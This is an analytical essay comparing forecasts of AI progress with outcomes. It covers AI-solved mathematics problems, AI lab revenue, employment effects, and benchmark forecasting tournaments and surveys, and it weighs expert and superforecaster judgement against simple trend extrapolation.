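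### Open problems in mathematics

In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Todd (2026) gives their median answer as about 2054 in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. All the respondents had published at leading AI venues, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. But in the previous year's edition, 2,778 such researchers collectively gave several other milestones at least a 50% chance of being reached by 2028 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

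In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven questions, the Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI released a solution to the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 6 October, it released papers on 372 other open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these were fully solved and that special cases were solved in another 27%. Of the 372 problems, 42% had a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

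One of the October papers proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The paper shows that the number of primes below x differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly x^(7/8). The hypothesis would lower the exponent to about 1/2. For x = 10^16, the two bounds are around 10^14 and 10^8. The mathematician Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had considered the weaker result "complete science fiction".

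The full proof followed 45 days later, on 20 November, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified the proof the next day with several proof-checkers. Alpöge and a colleague also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result that day. The survey's median forecast was about 28 years too late.

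Other forecasters had answered similar questions under quite different conditions. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on LEAP, a regular survey of experts, also counts substantial help from AI. Mantic's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem* displays a small play-money market.

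| Forecasters | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an open problem, such as a Millennium problem | Median about 2054 |
| Play-money market, July 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem | 55% in 2025–2029 |
| Metaculus, August 2025 | AI solves one independently, and a journal publishes the proof | 27% before 2030, median August 2035 |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | The same | 26.5% before 2030, median December 2035 |
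| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI solves one or substantially helps | 60% by 2040 |
| Todd | AI solves such a problem | 7% by December 2027 |

The market and the Metaculus forecasters gave very different answers within about a month of each other. The stricter conditions explain some of the gap, and the small numbers of participants (18 on Metaculus) may also contribute. Alpöge's proof would count for the LEAP question but probably not for the Metaculus one. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he guided the search himself and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He also released code without a paper.

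### Whether any series gave warning

A forecaster in 2024 could have started from how often Millennium problems had been solved. Mathematicians had solved one, in 2003, so seven problems had been open for about three years and six for another 21. That is one solution in 147 problem-years. At that rate, the chance that anyone would solve one of the remaining six between 2025 and 2027 was about 12%. Todd's 7% for AI alone was not especially low by that standard. AI then helped to solve two of the six within three months.

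The alternative was to forecast the milestone from benchmark scores. Todd attributes his miss partly to FrontierMath saturating faster than he expected. He had also expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new insights. His estimate depended on both how soon the benchmark would saturate and whether new insights would follow. For example, a forecaster who gave saturation by 2027 a 30% chance, and a solved open problem a 25% chance if that happened, would arrive at 7.5%. Being certain about saturation would have raised the forecast only to 25%.

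The first step had some chance of success, since the median forecaster in the AI Digest survey came within a point of the 2025 FrontierMath record. No data existed for the second step, because AI had never before saturated a benchmark of research-level mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) considers the recent months unprecedented in the history of science and suggests that the closest analogue is what professional Go players experienced after AlphaGo.

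Extrapolating METR's time horizons, first published in March 2025, would have given an earlier date than the survey did. Suppose a Millennium problem takes the equivalent of 40 years of one mathematician's work, or 80,000 hours. DeepSeek's R1 had a horizon of 27 minutes in January 2025, about 17 doublings short of that. At the historical pace of 210 days per doubling, those would take ten years, giving a date of early 2035. That is close to the Metaculus median but still more than eight years late. The estimate also applies a measure built on software tasks to mathematics, and the 80,000 hours is an invented figure.

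Benchmark scores were also misleading because they average over many problems, whereas the milestone needed only one success. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving any particular open problem. It would score zero on a benchmark of 300 such problems about three times in four, but it would have a 98% chance of solving at least one of 4,000. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, according to Leech and colleagues. The 63% of 372 that it fully solved amount to about 6% of the 4,000, which would look like a poor score on an ordinary benchmark.

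Trying thousands of problems works because mathematicians can discard failed proofs and attempts are cheap. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that an average result costs $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost the same, including them makes the cost of each of the 372 results about eleven times as high, which is still little for a problem that specialists had worked on for years.

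Todd's second reason assumes that open problems require new insight, and many may not. The mathematician Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that a technique he had used in his own work appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two unrelated problems. He called the solutions "deeply creative". In August 2026, Epoch AI had summarised mathematicians' view of AI's insights as the kind that people regularly have. Such insights can be enough to solve open problems when a model can try techniques from every field on thousands of them.

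A dated list of open problems that AI had solved would have given the best warning. The obvious candidates were the hundreds of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (August 2026) identified them as the source of AI's greatest mathematical successes. The list would have had few or no entries in 2024, so it could have given months of warning but not years, and only if forecasters used it. Between August 2025 and June 2026, the median date forecast on Metaculus shifted four months later while AI was making rapid progress in mathematics.

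### Revenue

Revenue is easier to forecast from its own past because companies have earned it continuously and in the same unit, but forecasts for 2025 were still far too low. In the AI Digest survey, conducted between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*), the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion. The result was $30.4 billion.

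If respondents took the out-of-date starting value as the figure for the end of 2024 and expected 3.4-fold growth, the error in that value would explain about 40% of the shortfall. But many of them wrote about revenue doubling or tripling each year, which fits the 2.5-fold annual growth needed to get from $4.7 billion in August 2024 to $16 billion in December 2025. Starting from the true figure of $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, that rate would also have led to only about $16 billion. On this reading, the whole shortfall came from underestimating growth, which was actually about 4.8-fold in 2025.

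Epoch AI considered whether respondents had misread the question and forecast revenue for the whole year instead of the annual rate reached at its end. The arithmetic makes this tempting. If revenue grew smoothly from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion, the total for the year was

(30.4 − 6.4) / ln(30.4/6.4) = $15.4 billion,

which almost matches the median forecast. But of the 33 respondents who explained their answers, nine referred explicitly to annualised revenue and only two clearly meant the full year. The survey had also given its starting value as an annualised figure, so anyone who multiplied it by a growth rate was answering the right question.

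Growth was faster still in 2026. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue reached $100 billion a year by July, 3.3 times the total for those two companies and xAI at the end of 2025. At that pace, revenue would grow between eight- and elevenfold in a year. Superforecasters had expected the two companies to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. In *AI 2027*, a scenario describing an unusually fast path to powerful AI, the largest company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic's actual revenue was about $65 billion a year.

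Part of the acceleration may come from adding companies together. Suppose OpenAI's revenue triples every year from its 2024 level of $5.5 billion, and Anthropic's grows tenfold a year from $0.9 billion. Their combined revenue then grows 4.0-fold in the first year and 5.5-fold in the second. It accelerates because Anthropic makes up more of the total, even though neither company's growth rate has changed. A data sheet for revenue should therefore have a row for each company.

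For the end of 2026, a forecaster can extend the July figure by five and a half months:

| Assumed pace | Annualised revenue, end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tripling each year | $165 billion |
| As in 2025 (4.8-fold a year) | $204 billion |
| As in the first half of 2026 | $274 billion |

Todd's own median for all the leading developers was $225 billion. In October he thought this might be too high, though he expected the result to fall within his range. Investors seem to expect growth to continue well beyond 2026. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed on the stock market in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, about 20 times its September revenue.

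A forecaster might also try to predict revenue from capability. Epoch AI raises the possibility that each extra point on its capabilities index translates into some amount of revenue. From December 2024 to November 2025, the record on the index rose from 142.7 to 153.1, while revenue grew 4.8-fold over the calendar year, or about 16% per point. From then to July 2026, the record rose by at most 9.4 points and revenue grew 3.3-fold, or at least 13% per point.

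The two periods agree well enough to suggest that revenue rises about 14% per point. But the record then rose from 162.5 at the start of September to 174 in November, which by the same rule would put revenue at about $450 billion, twice the forecast Todd suspected was too high. Customers may take months to make use of a better model, in which case the rule needs a lag. The two series may also have kept pace by chance, since any two quantities that rise steadily will show a ratio like this. Until there are more data, a forecaster is better off extrapolating from past revenue alone.

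### Employment, output and public concern

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on employment and output by October 2026, and Todd finds that they were right. AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, somewhat more than the 4% that most forecasters had predicted.

That figure helps explain why output has changed so little. If the 5.7% of tasks take up the same share of working time, and AI makes that time 25% more productive, total output would be about 1.4% higher. Spread over the three years since ChatGPT came out, the gain would be less than half a percentage point a year, which is hard to distinguish from normal economic fluctuations. The growth in revenue is consistent with this, because revenue of $100 billion a year is less than 0.1% of world output and could double several times before anyone noticed it in the total.

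The effect on jobs depends on how people divide work between themselves and AI. Epoch AI's polling finds that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task. If staff finish half of each task faster, their employer may ask them to do more or may hire fewer people, and neither the 5.7% figure nor a benchmark score can show which will happen.

Public concern about technology rose less than people expected. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The actual share was about 0.625%, up from around 0.4% a year earlier. Some of those who forecast more than 5% had expected AI to disrupt the job market and alarm the public. Their error came from predicting how AI capabilities would affect jobs and how the effect on jobs would change public opinion. The series is also a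 poor measure of small changes, because 0.625% of a poll of a thousand people is about six people.

Even the mathematical results have had little practical effect so far. Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knows of no direct practical implications of the October papers, but that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would surely find uses for some of them. A forecaster who had correctly predicted the proofs would still have needed to estimate how long mathematics takes to affect anything outside mathematics.

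### Why measured effects are small

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will transform society, but expect the pace to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Their position builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), which also classes electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

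These are two separate explanations. If AI is still weak at open-ended work, benchmark scores overstate what it can do, and better institutions would not help much. If organisations are slow to adapt, the scores may be accurate and the effects delayed until companies reorganise.

GPT-6 Astra did far worse on the Remote Labor Index, which is graded by people, than on machine-graded mathematics. But Claude Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high on the index two months later, so low scores on human-graded work may not last. The index's projects are well defined, unlike most jobs, so a model could score 80% and still fail at much open-ended work.

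Customers increased their spending on AI about 16-fold between the end of 2024 and July 2026, which is some evidence against the idea that organisations are slow to adopt it. But revenue measures only purchases, and buying a tool is much easier than reorganising a company around it.

Others expect effects to lag behind capability. Epoch AI describes two earlier turning points, when AI could hold a reasonable conversation about almost any topic and when it could make a decent attempt at almost any coding task. It guesses that fast, reliable computer use will produce another rise in adoption. On this view, usage jumps once models are good enough at a whole area of work, so flat employment so far is weak evidence that employment will stay flat.

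The lag might also shrink. Hashim and colleagues report that some people expect AI to be able to train a more powerful successor by itself as soon as summer 2027. Kapoor and colleagues reject as technological determinism the view that superintelligence would simply remove the obstacles to change. A forecaster who bases the lag on electricity assumes that Kapoor and colleagues are right, because people had to redesign the factories that used electricity.

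Several series could help to separate these explanations:

| Series | AI is weak at open-ended work | Organisations are slow to change | Effects follow after a lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on open-ended work compared with machine-graded tests | The gap stays wide | The gap closes, but hiring and output barely respond | The gap closes, and hiring and output respond later |
| Share of whole tasks that workers hand over to AI | Stays low in open-ended jobs everywhere | Rises first in newly founded companies | Rises first in the fields where models became capable first |
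| Output per worker in new and old companies | Rises little in either | Rises faster in new companies | Rises in both at about the same time |

The most useful comparison is between new and old companies, because both can buy the same models. A new company has no established way of working to change, so if it gains no more from AI than its older competitors, slow reorganisation is probably not the main obstacle. The comparison has to be within one industry, since new companies are more common in software, where AI is unusually capable.

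People who hold one of these views can say in advance what would count against it. Suppose someone who believes in a lag gives a 70% chance that freelance hiring will fall visibly by mid-2028, and someone who believes in slow organisations gives 20%. If hiring has not fallen visibly by then, a forecaster who had thought the two views equally likely should lower the probability of the lag view to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.8), or about 27%.

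## How forecasts of AI progress compared with the results

Enough forecasts of AI progress have reached their target dates to check how accurate they were, and whether extending a line through past data would have been more accurate. The main evidence comes from six exercises between 2019 and 2026. Most were tournaments or surveys, and one was a detailed scenario with numerical predictions.

### Language models in 2022 and 2023

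In August 2021 Steinhardt's research group commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 people forecast the record score on four benchmarks as of the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. They had little past data. The best published score on MATH was 6.9%, and GPT-3 had scored about 44% on MMLU.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error (points) |
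|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 too low |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 too low |
| CIFAR-10 under adversarial attack (image recognition) | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 too high |

The MATH and MMLU results were both outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. On MATH, the forecasters had thought a score of even 20% was extremely unlikely for 2022, and they did not expect a score above 50% until 2025.

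Most of the MATH error comes from one paper. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*, Google published Minerva one day before the deadline, when the best published score was still about 7%. If the paper had come out two days later, the forecast would have been almost six points too high instead of 38 points too low. The MMLU error doesn't depend on the timing of one paper, because DeepMind's Gopher had already passed the forecast in December 2021, with 60.0%.

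The prizes were small, about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind limited how wide a range people could enter. Neither problem explains the miss on MATH, because Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH record using software without that limit. The group gave roughly a 75% chance that the record would still be below 50.3% that year.

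Researchers' forecasts might have been even less accurate. In 2021, Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasters expected a score above 50% by 2025, and he thought most of his colleagues expected slower progress than he did.

Some groups did better in the second round. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares forecasts from mid-2022 with the records of June 2023, which were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Hypermind's medians were again too low, at 64.1% and 72.5%. The MMLU forecast was hard to defend even at the time, because a model combining the strengths of Google's Minerva and DeepMind's Chinchilla would have scored about 74%. Metaculus forecasters and Steinhardt himself were more optimistic and well calibrated.

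### The 2022 tournament of experts and superforecasters

From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another where they disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives results for the 38 questions that have resolved, including four on AI performance. One of the four was about QuALITY, a benchmark of questions about long texts.

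| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

When each probability is scored as a forecast of a yes-or-no event, superforecasters have an average log score of −2.60 and experts have an average of −1.55. Both groups were too pessimistic about AI progress, but the experts typically assigned almost three times as much probability to the actual outcome as the superforecasters did.

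Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. They weren't pessimistic about technology in general. For example, the superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Participants received new data on MATH during the tournament. In the first stage, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the 2024 record would exceed 55%, although Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time those forecasts were due. Steinhardt notes that the experts may have done better initially simply because they had heard of Minerva in time. Superforecasters later raised their forecasts. One participant cited Hypermind's miss as a warning against underestimating progress, but the final forecasts were still too low, as the table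 shows.

### Benchmarks compared with other measures

Forecasters have also overestimated some kinds of progress. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions from Metaculus on benchmarks, computing hardware, paper counts and economic indicators. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had clearly resolved by June 2023, using Metaculus' combined forecast at the time each question closed.

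These forecasts showed no overall bias, but only because errors in different categories cancelled out. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, about a quarter of the results in each category would have been above the 75th percentile and a quarter below the 25th. In the table, higher percentiles mean faster progress.

| Category | Resolved questions | Faster than the 75th percentile | Slower than the 25th percentile |
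|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 15 | 7 |
| Paper counts | 17 | 0 | 9 |
| Compute | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 0 | 3 |

On several benchmarks, forecasters put nearly all their probability close to the record at the time. For COCO, a test of finding objects in images, they gave a 50% chance that the record in June 2021 would be between 57.3 and 57.6. A paper published about a month after the question closed reported a score above that range, and the question resolved at 58.7.

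Their errors on paper counts had the opposite cause. The number of language-processing papers had been growing exponentially, and forecasters expected that to continue. Their median forecast for the year to January 2022 was about 9,600, but researchers posted only 8,066. The largest compute errors were on a question about graphics-card performance per dollar. A pandemic shortage and demand from cryptocurrency miners had pushed that figure down to a third of the forecast.

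Prieto doubts that every one of these measures tracks AI progress. Many of the supercomputers in the compute questions run physical simulations, not AI training, and paper counts over six months depend partly on conference deadlines. So the overestimates on non-benchmark questions are weaker evidence about AI than the underestimates on benchmarks.

The mean log score on the tournament's AI questions was 0.701, where 0 is the score for spreading probability evenly over the allowed range. The average for all numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17. The comparison is a little unfair because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on the site. But within the tournament, forecasts did not score worse on questions with a longer gap between closing and resolving.

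About 70% of the forecasts beat the even spread. By comparison, even a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice would beat an even spread over the eleven possible totals only two-thirds of the time, because only the totals from 5 to 9 are more likely than average.

Forecasts were better on an earlier series of Metaculus questions, from late 2019 and early 2020, answered by a mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts. Their average score was 1.766 on the 11 numerical questions that had resolved, and their forecasts showed no bias on these or on 23 yes-or-no questions. Prieto considers the sample too small to look for bias in separate categories, so it's unclear whether this group also underestimated progress on benchmarks.

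### Forecasts for 2025

The 421 people who answered the AI Digest survey around the end of 2024 had advantages over the Hypermind forecasters. The survey page showed them current scores, and AI models had already made measurable progress on most of the benchmarks. For each benchmark, 127 to 149 people gave valid 80% ranges, and the table includes the share of those ranges that contained the result.

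| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

The median forecasts were very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and 20 points too low on Cybench. On average, 81% of respondents' 80% ranges contained the result, but this average covers only five outcomes, and the OSWorld figure may date from before the organisers revised that result upwards. Respondents underestimated revenue by about half, and only 58% of their ranges for it contained the result.

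Some respondents expected developers to withhold high Cybench scores and also wrote that the benchmark looked hard, but did not check how quickly scores had been rising. On SWE-bench Verified, some expected fast progress because developers were competing on it. Epoch AI finds those arguments mostly sound but is unsure why scores did not get closer to 90%.

The median FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly because forecasts that were too low before o3's release offset ones that were too high afterwards. The median was about 30% below the eventual result before the release and about 10% above it afterwards. Epoch AI's reviewer also expected too much after o3, writing in May 2025 that the record would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year.

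The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its numbers with events and calculated how fast each measure was moving relative to the scenario. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's, and by July the estimate based on newer data was about 75%. At these rates, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months and 16 months.

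The overall figure depends on how they average. Giving each category equal weight produces 58% to 66%, depending on the method, while giving each prediction equal weight produces a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The individual measures vary widely:

- The scenario had the SWE-bench Verified record rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual record was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13.
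- OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the forecasting model behind the scenario. But the graph published with it contained an error, and growth was only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on that graph.

The scenario described the path its authors thought most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast. They should therefore have expected actual progress to be somewhat slower than the scenario, so progress at 65% to 75% of the scenario's pace is a smaller forecasting error than it looks.

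### The LEAP panel and Todd's review

The LEAP panel has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. AI models exceeded some of the panel's benchmark forecasts within weeks.

In November and December 2025, panellists forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The experts' median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

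That miss is less certain than it looks, because the section had only 15 problems. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that when the forecasts began, the four leading models had each solved one problem and had solved three between them. GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that solves a fifth of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about 16% of the time. But Todd gives an even higher record of 53% by the end of 2025, so the panel's forecast was probably too low anyway.

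Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro for the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. On FrontierMath he forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The record was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Part of that rise came from correcting faulty problems, but his 32% forecast was too low even on the old version.

More than half a year earlier, AI Digest respondents had forecast 40% for the end of 2025. Their forecast may have been higher because the survey started from OpenAI's own, higher score for o3.

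Todd says he made two errors in his early forecasts. He judged progress in percentage points, which understates gains at low scores. He was also unsure in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he put many of his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one.

In Epoch AI's two-line fit, the record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. If the faster pace continues, a forecast made in March 2025 that assumed the midpoint of the two rates, 11.9 points a year, would be 6.3 points too low by the end of 2026, or about five months of progress at the faster pace.

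The midpoint was still a reasonable central estimate, provided the range around it included the faster trend. Todd's formal forecasts on the panel fared better than his FrontierMath numbers suggest. Three of the five results fell within his ranges, and the other two showed much faster progress than he expected.

In his October 2026 review, he also finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated recent progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it by less. He finds company leaders somewhat too optimistic, and estimates that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

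### Comparison with simple extrapolation

The best general evidence on extrapolation comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' forecasts with those of two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Individual participants did not beat either algorithm. The median of all participants' forecasts was far more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, but it did not beat the trend forecast.

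The algorithms had an advantage because many of the 38 questions were about slow-changing quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. AI benchmarks are less stable, so it is worth calculating what extrapolation would have predicted on specific AI questions.

| Question | Extrapolation from earlier data | Human median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 7% (no trend available) | 12.7% (Hypermind) | 50.3% |
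| MATH, June 2023 | 85% in points, 89% on the logit scale | 74% (Metaculus) | 69.6% |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | 46% in points, 59% on the logit scale | 60% (AI Digest) | 72.6% |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.7 hours at the long-run pace, 5.8 at the recent pace | 3.4 hours (LEAP experts) | At least 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

For MATH in 2022, past scores alone showed no trend to extend, and the human forecast was closer to the result than an assumption of no change. Owen's earlier paper for Epoch AI, *How predictable is language model benchmark performance*, concludes that performance can be predicted only after models have made some progress, because a steep rise is hard to foresee from low scores.

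A base rate from other benchmarks could have widened the range of forecasts. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the record had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. That almost matches what happened on MATH, but it is a single case that is easy to pick in hindsight. Under Erdil and Sevilla's formula, a typical first improvement would have raised the MATH record only to about 8%. The actual gain on MATH was 2.6 on the logit scale, almost as large as o3's gain of 2.7 on FrontierMath.

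MMLU had slightly more data in 2021, but the extrapolated score depended on how a forecaster used it. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in July 2020, and another model, UnifiedQA, scored 48.9% that October. A line through those scores reaches about 90% by June 2022. If a forecaster instead treated 48.9% as still the best comparable score in August 2021 and measured the pace up to then, the line would reach only 53%. The human forecast of 57.1% was closer to the actual 67.5% than either extrapolation.

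For OSWorld, the calculation extends the rise in scores between April 2024 (about 12%) and the end of November (24.5%). On the logit scale, the resulting forecast nearly matches the survey median, and both were too low. Extrapolating in percentage points gave a worse forecast. A mechanical forecast would therefore not have helped respondents. The match between the logit forecast and the survey median could be a coincidence, since many respondents based their forecasts on how hard computer use seemed.

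The time-horizon question is a better test because the past data were relatively good. In April and May 2026, panellists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. They had a starting value of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

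If 80% horizons grow as fast as 50% horizons, a horizon of 1.5 hours on 20 April would reach 5.8 hours by 31 December at METR's doubling time since 2023 (131 days), or 3.7 hours at its doubling time since 2019 (196 days). The experts' median implies slower growth still, with a doubling every 216 days. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

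Todd forecast 6 hours, close to the faster extrapolation, and considers the forecast on track. The final result could still be nearer the slower extrapolation. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about 40 hours and the same slope as Claude Opus 4.6, its 80% horizon is about 4 hours.

The longer-range forecast is further from the trend. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Extending the trend from April puts this in March 2027 at the faster rate and August 2027 at the slower one. The superforecasters' median was 2028, and the public's was 2037.

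These comparisons can't show whether people would forecast better with a data sheet. None of the six exercises randomly assigned forecasters to work with or without historical data, so differences between groups could come from expertise, incentives or the date of the forecast as easily as from data.

The AI Digest survey happens to allow a weak test of how the starting score people saw affected their forecasts. Its starting score for SWE-bench Verified stayed out of date for some time after OpenAI announced o3, so someone could compare people who answered between the announcement and the correction with those who answered afterwards. The test is weak because the two groups may differ in other ways and some of the first group had probably heard about o3.

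### Why forecasters underestimated benchmarks

Ignoring trends explains some of the errors. Cybench respondents who wrote only that the benchmark looked hard left out relevant evidence, and the COCO forecasters gave too little probability to another ordinary improvement. On the time-horizon question, the panel's median was below even the older, slower trend, so surprise at the recent acceleration can't explain the low forecast. Some panellists may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but there was no sign of one in the progress up to May.

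Other errors occurred because trends sped up. Todd knew about both a slower and a faster trend but gave the faster one too little weight. The shift to reasoning models in 2024 made it reasonable to doubt any single past rate. Expecting acceleration also led to errors, since *AI 2027* assumed more of it than happened in 2025. The large overestimates of paper counts came from following the trend, so trusting every trend more wouldn't be enough to fix forecasters' errors.

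It is harder to tell whether forecasters have learned from their mistakes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AI forecasting, reports that machine-learning researchers improved by the second year of Steinhardt's experiment while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. But the evidence on researchers came mostly from informal conversations in the first year and from formal forecasts in the second. Steinhardt thinks the extra effort put into the formal forecasts explains part of the improvement. He also evaluated only two benchmarks and judged the XPT forecasts before their 2024 questions had resolved.

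According to Planned Obsolescence, AI researchers' forecasts of milestones in a 2016 survey were fairly well calibrated overall, though they underestimated progress in language and overestimated it in robotics. Their forecasts in the 2022 survey were less accurate. Researchers expected that AI would not be able to do some tasks, such as writing a high-school history essay, for years, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 did them within months.

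More recent forecasts have a mixed record. AI Digest respondents forecast most benchmark results well, and Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected his two errors in late 2025. At about that time, LEAP experts' forecasts for programming were still too low. By spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters expected slightly faster progress on time horizons than its experts did, the reverse of the pattern in the XPT. The superforecasters may have learned from earlier misses, though LEAP and the XPT had different participants and questions.

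A survey's accuracy also depends on who chooses to take part. The AI Digest recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter. Half of its respondents expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome. A group with those beliefs will do well in a year of fast progress even if its members have no special skill at forecasting.

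Epoch AI compared respondents within the survey. Those who expected such AI by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmarks and the others averaged +0.059, a difference well within chance. So early timelines did not make individual respondents more accurate. Selection could still have affected the results, because even the respondents with later timelines had chosen to follow AI closely. Steinhardt also acknowledges that experts who volunteer formal forecasts may be better informed than their colleagues.

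Many of the errors also share a cause, so a few developments that forecasters missed can produce many errors in the same direction. The Hypermind and XPT questions on MATH and MMLU covered the same advances in language models. The 32 benchmark questions in the Metaculus tournament used only 13 measures, most of them at two or three dates.

The superforecasters' four probabilities in the XPT show how much this matters. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would have been

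0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003,

or about 1 in 32,000. If one development could cause all four together, the chance could be as high as the smallest of the four probabilities, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The first number would be overwhelming evidence that the superforecasters were badly miscalibrated. The second could be bad luck, although it is still a reason for doubt.

Grouped by cause, the questions fall into roughly three episodes: the image and text benchmarks of 2021 and 2022, the jump in language models in 2022 and 2023, and the reasoning models released from late 2024. Most forecasts were too low in each episode, with the AI Digest survey as the main exception. If errors in either direction were equally likely, forecasts would be too low in all three episodes one time in eight. Forecasters therefore have some reason to adjust benchmark forecasts upwards, but much less than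 if each missed question had a separate cause.
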